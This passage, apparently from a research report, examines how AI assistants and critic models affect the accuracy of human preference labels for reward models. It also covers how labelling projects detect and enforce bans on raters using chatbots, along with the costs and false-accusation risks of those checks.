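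Average accuracy could therefore improve as models become more accurate and more persuasive, but raters would no longer catch any of the assistant's mistakes. A project that supplies its own assistant could limit the length of the assistant's answers, since a similar limit removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that limit on political arguments, so a developer would still need to test whether it helps raters spot wrong verdicts.

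## Rules that allow language models under conditions

A ban on language models makes labels less accurate when raters would have consulted a model that is better at the task than they are. How often that happens depends on the model and the subject. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports several models' scores on JudgeBench, where exactly one of two responses is correct and guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
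|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

The project allowed its raters to consult all four models. o3-mini would have given them excellent advice about programs, but GPT-4o's advice on hard knowledge questions would have been about as good as guessing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are stronger, so a ban probably deprives raters of more useful help now than it did then.

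JudgeBench has no scores for ordinary raters, but OpenAI has compared models with people directly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that models caught far more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors. The contractors could run the code and look things up in reference manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't know particular Python libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot.

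*Skywork-Reward-V2* also claims that models are more reliable than raters on maths and code. In its only measurement, the researchers relabelled a set of pairs by four methods and counted how often each method matched the gold labels. The results don't separate maths and code from other subjects, and they suggest that raters are more reliable than models on objective questions in general.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
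|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People alone scored higher than language models alone, even though the gold labels came from raters who could consult language models, which favours any method that uses similar ones. The method in the last row also benefits because its examples came from the same gold set. The table therefore supports combining people and models on objective questions, but the raw numbers overstate the benefit. On subjective pairs, human curation with models scored one point higher than people alone.

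### What Skywork's raters must do

Under the *Skywork-Reward-V2* protocol, raters get AI help before they open any tool. Language models first describe each pair's type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, and what qualities the user would want. They also write a guideline for judging that pair. For the football question, the guideline might be to give more weight to the right winner than to the right date.

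The researchers checked 500 of these descriptions by hand. The task category was correct in 96.2% of them and the objectivity label in 87.4%, and the guidelines scored an average of 4.03 out of 5. The errors in the objectivity label matter because the protocol sets different rules for objective and subjective pairs. Raters correct the descriptions in the gold set as they work.

Raters must use a search engine to check facts. For code, they tell a language model to run the program and check that it works. They may also consult specialised maths or coding models and a long list of general ones, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o-series, and versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers call the result "human annotation" despite this help. The protocol strictly prohibits relying entirely on models, and the rater is responsible for the final judgement.

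The instruction about code only works if the model can run programs, because the output of a real run is evidence that anyone can reproduce. A model that can't run programs may still describe what the code would print, and the rater could easily mistake that prediction for a test result.

It's harder to say what counts as relying entirely on a model. Suppose a rater reads both responses, sees that a model rated Response 2 higher, notices nothing wrong with that and enters +2. The rater has made the final judgement, but the label may only repeat the model's rating. A clearer rule would state what raters must do themselves, such as opening a source for the claim that decides which response is better. The search requirement comes close to this.

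The project's small size probably made a vague rule less of a problem. It had fewer than 20 trained raters, some of whom also wrote the paper, and they could presumably discuss doubtful cases. A rule that depends on each person's judgement would be much harder to apply to NVIDIA's thousands of raters.

### Verdicts that arrive before the rater reads

To save time, the project runs many of the model checks in advance. For pairs marked as objective, a model receives the conversation with one response and judges whether that response is correct. The rater then sees the verdicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* says only that the rater still reads the response "in general". It reports a drastic gain in efficiency, because raters no longer have to question a model themselves.

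Having a model judge one response at a time prevents it from favouring whichever response comes first and weakens self-preference. It can also leave the rater a substantial part of the judgement. Both football answers contain a mistake, for example, so a strict model would mark both incorrect, and the rater would still have to decide which mistake matters more.

Separate verdicts can also warn the rater about a model's mistakes, but not reliably. Suppose exactly one response is correct and each verdict is right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, both verdicts are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, the two responses get the same verdict, so the rater knows to check them. But a single false memory can make both verdicts wrong. A model that remembers England as the winner of Euro 2024 would mark the England answer correct and the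 Spain answer incorrect, and the rater would have no warning that the result was backwards.

The Google DeepMind study gives good reason to worry about this, since showing raters a verdict with reasoning made them much worse at catching the assistant's mistakes. Skywork's raters had more training than those crowdworkers, which may have helped, but some of their labels took only ten seconds. That is too little time to search for anything, so those labels must have rested on an obvious difference between the responses, the rater's own knowledge or a verdict already on the page.

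### Does the full protocol make better training data?

The researchers tested their protocol with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The same raters then curated three sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and the researchers measured the reward model each set produced.

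| What raters had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with written attributes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The tools and the rules for using them added 2.1 points to what the written guidelines achieved. Because the raters labelled different pairs in each condition, the researchers first trained reward models on the three sets and found that their scores differed by at most 0.6 points. If that whole difference favoured the full protocol, the tools would still have added 1.5 points. A correction of the same size would almost eliminate the 0.7-point advantage of written guidelines over no guidelines.

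Raters gained access to search and language models in the same step of the ablation, so it can't show which of them helped. NVIDIA could cite the result to support encouraging search, and another developer could cite it to support allowing chatbots. A fourth set, labelled with search but no language models, would have separated the two effects. The middle condition also involved AI help, because models wrote its attributes and guidelines.

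Part of the 3.2 points probably came from a later step in the pipeline, in which models label additional pairs using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In a separate comparison, *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes a gain of 2.3 points to human curation and another 0.9 to those examples. These add up to 3.2, which suggests that the full protocol's score includes both. In that case, the ablation measures both how accurate the raters' labels are and how well they work as examples for models.

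The benchmarks could also make raters who consult models look better than they are. One benchmark, RMB, uses ratings from GPT-4, although people then checked its data. A rater who followed GPT-4o's advice might produce labels that match GPT-4's ratings whether or not those ratings were right. Other benchmarks in the set use answers that a program can verify, but the ablation gives only an average across the whole set.

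Finally, the ablation covers only one of the process's eight rounds. Each round builds on the one before and takes a long time to label, so the researchers considered a full test impractical. The tools' advantage could grow or shrink in later rounds.

One comparison covered all eight rounds, and it supports the rule against relying entirely on models. The reward model ended at 74.2 when models filtered the data without human guidance, and at 79.0 when the process included human labels. Reversing labels that looked wrong, instead of discarding them, raised these scores to 74.5 and 83.0 respectively.

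### Assistants that only look for faults

A developer can also give raters an AI assistant that does one narrow job. For example, OpenAI built assistants that point out faults in a response, while the rater still makes the overall judgement.

In an early example, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) gave raters a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it. The raters listed as many faults in the summary as they could. Some also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The summaries came from the same model or from people, some of whom had deliberately hidden a flaw in theirs.

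Raters with the assistant found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged similar shares of the criticisms valid, 71% from assisted raters and 73% from the others. But assisted raters made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

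The assistant also made raters more critical. On summaries written by the model, unassisted raters found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With the assistant, they found something to criticise 78% of the time and the average fell to 4.9. Some of that drop was probably deserved, but a rater who is shown eight complaints may also give a good summary a lower score.

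The experiment closest to preference labelling was less encouraging. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help raters compare responses, and treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer. Criticisms written by people made raters significantly more accurate, but those written by the model gave only small gains that could have been chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed so much labelling. Using the five people's judgement as the standard may have hidden some of the benefit, because if the model revealed a flaw that all five had missed, a rater who took it into account would have been marked wrong.

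Two years later, McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a system trained specifically to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind that ranked highly. Knowing about the inserted bugs made the ranking easier, because a contractor who doesn't understand a program can't easily tell whether a criticism of it is true.

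Assisted contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already in the answer box. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews.

A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs and also invents more. CriticGPT controls this by writing 28 candidate reviews of a program and choosing the one with the highest value of

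$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

where λ sets how much a longer review is worth. Say a review with two criticisms scores 1.0 and one with five scores 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short review wins. With λ at 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best chatbot, because they considered it too expensive to collect data and train separately for each one. For preference labels, short reviews may be better. If the critic misses a bug, the rater is about as well informed as they would have been without help, unless they take the lack of a warning as a sign that the code is correct. But an invented bug can make the rater prefer the worse program, or see a difference between two equally good ones.

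OpenAI also ran the critic on existing ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a person reviewed the response alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases reported a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" responses without criticisms gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

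The critic clearly drew reviewers' attention to responses they would otherwise have approved, but the two figures don't measure how much it improved their accuracy. The 24% covers only responses that the critic had flagged, which were probably already worse. There were also no gold labels, so some reviewers may have accepted problems that the critic invented. Reviewers reported no serious problem in the other 76% of flagged responses, so they weren't accepting every flag.

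Neither OpenAI paper tested whether help from a critic leads to a better chatbot. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs will help, but warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases that might harm training.

More recent assistants, such as Google DeepMind's fact-checker and the one on RedNote's rating page, do more than list faults. Some developers expect to depend on tools like these. Shah and colleagues argue that supervision gets harder the more an AI system's abilities exceed the supervisor's, so Google DeepMind's plan for sufficiently powerful systems doesn't rely only on people. Under such a plan, a total ban on AI help would eventually have to end, and the conditions on its use would matter more.

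### What each safeguard prevents

If raters enter a label before they see any AI advice, the developer keeps one judgement that the AI didn't influence. Designs like this reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment but didn't remove it. Both OpenAI projects showed raters the criticisms from the start, so neither tested this design with an AI critic. Skywork already runs its model checks in advance, so it could add this safeguard with little extra work by hiding the verdicts until the rater has entered a first label. The rater would still have to reconsider some pairs, which would reduce the time saved.

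If the model shows evidence without a verdict, the rater has to draw the conclusion. This safeguard has the most direct support, because quotations alone did no measurable harm in the Google DeepMind study. Evidence seems to help less when it accompanies a conclusion. When Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotes to a model's criticisms, raters saved a little under a minute but found no more faults. Highlighting the words that a criticism shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

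A critic model produces claims about errors but doesn't choose the better response, so its output falls between evidence and a verdict. Developers could make these claims easier to check. CriticGPT already attaches each comment to the lines it criticises. For code, a project could also require the critic to supply an input that makes the program fail, which the rater could run. This would usually expose invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't try this, and it wouldn't work for complaints about style.

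Choosing an assistant unrelated to the models under comparison reduces the risk of self-preference, but it does little about shared mistakes, because models from different companies often get the same things wrong. OpenAI's two experiments can't show how much an unrelated assistant helps, since they tested only critics closely related to the models they criticised. Saunders and colleagues showed that a model can help people find faults in its own writing. They also found signs that models can recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it, and a rater who sees only the explanations would miss those faults.

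This safeguard is also hard to apply to old data. Skywork's pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them included AI-written prompts or responses. Project staff would need to know which model wrote each response before choosing an unrelated assistant.

A developer can log how raters use the assistant. McAleese and colleagues recorded which comments contractors kept, removed, edited or added, and Saunders and colleagues found that raters edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted. Such records are easy to collect when the assistant is on the rating page, but hard to interpret. A rater who keeps every comment may be agreeing with good comments or deferring to bad ones, and the developer can tell which only by including items with known answers. The log also misses any use of a chatbot in another tab. Neither paper tested whether raters work more carefully when they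 know they are being logged.

Marking AI-assisted labels stops a developer from mistaking them for independent human judgements, though it doesn't make them more accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* separates human labels from model labels, but its "human" labels include those from raters who consulted a model. If those labels had also been marked, the researchers could have checked their four labelling methods against people who had no AI help, which would have been much fairer to the unassisted raters.

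Marks would also let a developer test the other safeguards during normal work. A project could label the same pairs with and without an assistant, train a reward model on each set, and compare the two models on questions with verified answers. Skywork's ablation was similar, but it used different pairs for each condition and added search and language models at the same time.

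## How bans are enforced and how often they are broken

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often raters consult a chatbot while choosing between two responses. The nearest evidence comes from crowdworkers who wrote summaries or answered surveys. Estimates of how many used AI range from almost none to 84%, depending on the platform, the task and how the researchers measured it.

### Estimates from summaries and surveys

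In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid 44 workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar for each medical abstract they summarised. They had trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) counting only those it rated at least 98% likely to be AI-written. Keystroke records gave some support, since the classifier marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But the sample is small, so even the lower estimate has a plausible range of 20% to 45%.

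The next month, the researchers and new co-authors repeated the task on Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). About a third of 168 summaries looked AI-written. They then split 720 more workers into nine groups to see whether asking people not to use a chatbot, or making one harder to use, had any effect. These are the results for four of the groups:

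| What workers were told or prevented from doing | Classifier's estimate of AI use | Workers who admitted it | Strict evidence, such as pasted text from ChatGPT's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Asked directly not to use a chatbot | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

The direct request cut admissions by about four fifths but the classifier's estimate by only about an eighth. With roughly 80 people in each group, chance could explain some of this. Still, a ban may reduce admissions of chatbot use more than it reduces use itself. Across all nine groups, only 11 of the 31 workers whom the strict evidence identified as chatbot users admitted it. The 0.0% in the last row is also unreliable, because disabling paste removes much of the evidence of chatbot use.

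The most recent figures come from July and August 2025, when Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged as suspect anyone who admitted using a chatbot, who pasted an answer to every written question, or who both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, using the same survey and pay. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have controlled many of the accounts.

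Xu and Malkin also asked a separate group of 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, and found no sign that any of them did. But the 8% in the first group was only four people, so the difference could be chance. The fall from about a third of Prolific workers in 2023 to 8% in 2025 isn't good evidence that AI use declined, because the 100-word medical summary in 2023 was harder to write than the short opinion in 2025, and the researchers used different methods to detect AI use.

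Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. This counts researchers who noticed it at least once, so it is little evidence of how many workers use AI.

Unlike these platforms, labelling companies can train raters, bind them with contracts and dismiss them. News reports show that some of their raters use AI anyway, but not how often. Futurism describes internal Scale AI documents that the magazine Inc. obtained in 2025 about "Bulba Experts", a programme that was supposed to provide Google with experts to train its AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish and reasoning written by GPT, and in many cases still got paid.

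In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI. One contractor told Cox (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026) that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which recruits such contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It also said it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

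### Why a click leaves less trace

A −2 on NVIDIA's scale looks the same whether the rater spent ten minutes comparing the pair or copied a chatbot's verdict. Reviewers can at least examine the vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure of a written justification. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, 2025) similarly point out that AI-text detectors have nothing to analyse in a multiple-choice answer.

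Browser records are also less useful for detecting banned tools when raters click a rating than when they write text. Xu and Malkin relied mostly on pasted text, and raters don't paste anything to enter a number. The page can record that a rater copied part of a response and switched to another tab, but raters also do this when they look up a claim in a search engine, which NVIDIA encourages. Switching tabs is therefore weaker evidence of a violation on projects that allow more research.

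A rater may have chosen a label themselves even if a chatbot seems to have written the justification. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. All three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think some people had a chatbot write their text but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves, without paying much attention.

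If raters behave this way, an AI-written justification could accompany a careless label that no AI influenced, or a careful label from someone who wanted help with their English. Such a justification is a good reason to have someone else label the pair again, but it doesn't prove that the rater copied the label from an AI.

### What each check can establish

Many projects mix in items with gold labels, which measure a rater's accuracy but not how the rater reached the answer. Suppose a project tests raters on 20 such items and requires 16 correct answers. An honest rater who is right 75% of the time has a 41% chance of passing, while someone who copies a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. The test would remove honest raters much more often than copiers.

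A project could instead choose pairs that popular chatbots get wrong and look for raters who repeatedly make the same mistakes. Honest raters would make some of those mistakes too, so one or two matches would mean little. As *How Humans Help LLMs* points out, preference data typically has no true label, so these tests work only for pairs where one response is clearly better.

Known-answer items are more useful against raters who don't try. Another contractor told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Items with obvious answers should catch this, but a ban on chatbots doesn't prevent it.

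Timing can show that a rater didn't read everything. In NVIDIA's dataset, the average conversation and its two responses total about 6,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words), which most people need around four minutes to read. A rater who labels an example of that length in 40 seconds has probably skipped a lot of it, but may have guessed rather than asked a chatbot.

A slow rater may also be using AI. Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes to complete Xu and Malkin's survey, compared with six for other participants, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI use, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

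Paste records can give more direct evidence. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's page. But about 31% of participants copied or pasted something, so a single copy or paste is weak evidence. Counting tab switches produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users, and counting mouse clicks didn't help.

Disabling copy and paste isn't clearly a good way to enforce a ban on chatbots. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Disabling it on a rating page would also stop honest raters from copying a claim into a search engine.

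AI-text detectors estimate how much a passage resembles a model's writing. In a 2023 test by Veselovsky and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Their own classifier was right at least 97% of the time, but they built it for one task and one chatbot. Raters' justifications are much shorter than those summaries, which makes detection harder.

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) tests for false alarms using answers written before ChatGPT came out. Four of its seven surveys date from 2021, so a detector that marks one of their answers as AI-written is almost certainly wrong. A labelling company could test its own detector the same way if it has justifications that raters wrote before ChatGPT.

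One document that Cox obtained tells reviewers, who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, not to use GPTZero or any similar tool because they are unreliable. Reviewers look instead for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and the document tells them to judge the overall pattern. Human judgement did fairly well in Xu and Malkin's study. Of the participants whom two readers suspected, 80% had also pasted text suspiciously or admitted using AI. But the readers did not suspect 11 people who had done so, and suspected six who had not. Nobody knows for certain who used a chatbot, so either the readers or the other evidence could be wrong in those cases.

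Monitoring software can record what is on a rater's screen. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026) reports that Mercor required a worker, given the pseudonym Katya, to install such software before she could start. A screenshot of a chatbot next to the rating page would be strong evidence that the rater broke a ban on chatbots, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot changed the label.

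Screenshots also create a confidentiality risk, one of the problems a ban on outside chatbots is meant to reduce. At least seven class-action lawsuits followed a data breach at Mercor. According to PYMNTS (*AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2026), the lawsuits allege that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers, and that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor said it complies with the law and strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". Meta paused its work with the company.

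Labelling companies can also expose confidential material without any monitoring. TechRepublic (*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*) summarises a Business Insider review of 85 documents from Scale AI projects. Anyone with the link could open them, and they included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's work.

### Scoring raters without gold labels

A developer can also look for signs of copying in the labels. Copying raises agreement between raters, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues measure how much raters agree beyond what a language model's answers would explain.

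The developer has a model label the pairs, then groups them by the model's answer. Within each group, a rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the same pair and loses a point if their labels on two different pairs match. The second comparison shows how often the two raters would match without looking at the same pair.

Response A might be better in 80% of the pairs for which the model chose it. In that case, two careful raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of these pairs. Each chooses A 74% of the time, so their labels on different pairs match about 62% of the time. Their average score is 0.82 − 0.62, or 0.20.

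A rater who copies the model chooses A for every pair in the group. The copier's label matches a careful rater's 74% of the time, whether the two labels are for the same pair or different pairs, so the copier's average score is 0. Two copiers match 100% of the time in both comparisons and also score 0.

More generally, a careful rater's expected score is half of

$$I(X_i; X_j \mid Z) = \sum_{z} P(z) \sum_{a,b} \left| P(X_i = a, X_j = b \mid z) - P(X_i = a \mid z)\,P(X_j = b \mid z) \right|$$

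Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the labels that raters $i$ and $j$ would give after doing the work, and $Z$ is the label from the developer's model. The sum measures how much one rater's label reveals about the other's when the developer already knows $Z$. With more than two possible labels, the method treats two labels as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

Careful raters are sure to outscore copiers only under certain assumptions. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are the labels that the two raters would get from chatbots, the main one is

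$$I(X_i; X_j \mid Z) > \max\big(I(Z_i; Z_j \mid Z),\; I(Z_i; X_j \mid Z)\big)$$

After accounting for the developer's model, two careful raters must have more in common than two copiers, or than a copier and a careful rater. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that this generally held when the copiers used the same model as the developer. If the copiers use a different model, the developer's labels may not explain enough of what they have in common, so the developer has to guess which chatbot raters are likely to use.

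The guarantee also covers only raters who, on each pair, either do the work or submit a copied or random label. It would extend to raters who form an opinion and then let a chatbot change it only if the developer's model accounted for nearly everything the chatbots' labels share with one another and with the truth, and in the tests it didn't. The method is therefore better at finding raters who skip the work than at finding the kind of deference that the Google DeepMind experiment measured.

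The researchers tested the method on 10,461 pairs that Prolific workers had labelled. Real datasets don't record who cheated, so the researchers replaced some raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They calculated how likely a randomly chosen real rater was to outscore a randomly chosen cheater, where guessing gives 0.5. Their method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 for simple agreement and 0.70 for the best alternatives. In the worst tenth of trials, simple agreement scored 0.40 or lower, so it ranked cheaters above real raters more often than not.

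Even at 0.85, a real rater scores below a cheater about 15% of the time. Some of the real raters may themselves have copied labels or guessed, which would make the method look worse than it is. But the raters in this dataset labelled about 180 pairs each, while NVIDIA's labelled 20 to 30, so scores for NVIDIA's raters would be much noisier. A low score is a reason to check a rater's work more closely, but it is too weak to justify dismissal by itself.

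Another problem is that honest raters can have different tastes. Their labels then have less in common, and a rater with an unusual preference can score as badly as one who copies. Screening can then change the preferences recorded in the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They screened for inconsistency, not AI use, but any rule that removes raters could have a similar effect.

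### Tools that blur the rule

Projects that ban chatbots must also decide whether to allow ordinary software that contains a language model. The OpenAI project document explicitly forbids reviewers to use Grammarly or AI translation when they review work or write feedback and comments. Neither the passages Cox quotes nor Mercor's statement mentions code completion or AI-written answers on search pages.

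A grammar corrector usually changes the justification after the rater has already chosen a label, so it poses little risk to the label, but it can make the rater's own reasoning look AI-written. Veselovsky and colleagues asked in 2023 whether spellchecked text should count as synthetic, and researchers still can't distinguish corrected text from generated text well. Xu and Malkin count both polishing a text and generating all of it as AI use, because the two look the same in their data. NVIDIA requires justifications to have no spelling or grammar mistakes, which gives raters more reason to use a corrector.

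Translation can affect the label more directly because it changes what the rater reads. If a Korean response is awkward but the translation is fluent, the rater can't see the awkwardness. If the translation gets a date wrong, the rater may penalise the response for a mistake it doesn't contain. A project that hires people for their language skills has good reason to forbid translating the responses, but it could still let raters translate a foreign web page they use as a source.

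AI answers on search pages are the closest thing to a banned chatbot. A ban on reading them would be very hard to enforce, because browser records would show only a visit to a search engine, which the project allows. A rule requiring raters to link their sources would be easier to check.

Code completion suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types. If a rater is writing a test, it might suggest the expected result, and that suggestion could be wrong. The rater would then compare the program's real output with a wrong answer. Tests supplied by the project would reduce this risk without anyone having to monitor the rater's code editor.

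### Pay, time limits and accusations

Payment rules can penalise raters for doing the research that the guidelines encourage. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. AlgorithmWatch (*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*) interviewed more than 50 contractors for Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors, and also reports reduced pay for overtime.

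Suppose a project pays $30 an hour but covers at most 15 minutes per pair. A rater who spends 25 minutes checking a difficult pair earns $7.50, or $18 an hour. If the project withholds pay for late work, they earn nothing. A rater who asks a chatbot and finishes on time gets the full rate. The pressure to use a chatbot is greater if the pair is beyond the rater's knowledge and the project doesn't let them skip it.

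It isn't clear how much these incentives matter. Xu and Malkin found no increase in AI use when they doubled both the length of their survey and the pay. MTurk and Prolific participants received the same pay, so pay alone can't explain the large difference between the platforms. But neither survey lasted more than about ten minutes, and neither withheld pay from slow participants.

Insecure work gives raters another reason to hurry. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. When Mercor offered her another project, evaluating chatbot conversations, she worked until she had to sleep because she feared it would end too. Futurism (*Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*) also reports that Mercor's contracts often end without warning.

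Raters can also lose their work over suspected AI use. One contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI because they "needed a little boost", and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Cox doesn't report a case of a company dismissing someone who hadn't used AI, but such a mistake would be hard to correct. The OpenAI project document tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, because people could then hide the signs more easily, so a rater who has done nothing wrong can't respond to the evidence.

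How many accusations are false depends on how many raters break the rule. Suppose a check catches 90% of raters who use chatbots and wrongly accuses 5% of those who don't. Applied to 1,000 raters, it would give these results:

| Raters who use chatbots | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 8% | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 84% | 756 | 8 | 1% |

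A check that works well on MTurk could therefore produce mostly false accusations in a carefully managed project. If a ban reduces AI use, later accusations also become more likely to be false unless the check improves. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people have started to use words that chatbots use often, which may put some honest writers at particular risk of false accusation.

Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 25 excluded the suspect answers and 12 kept them with a mark. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. If the suspicion is wrong, excluding or relabelling one pair does a project very little harm, but blocking a rater can deprive that person of income and the project of someone who may have been giving it independent judgements. Before removing anyone, a company could show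 them the evidence and let someone other than the original reviewer hear an appeal.
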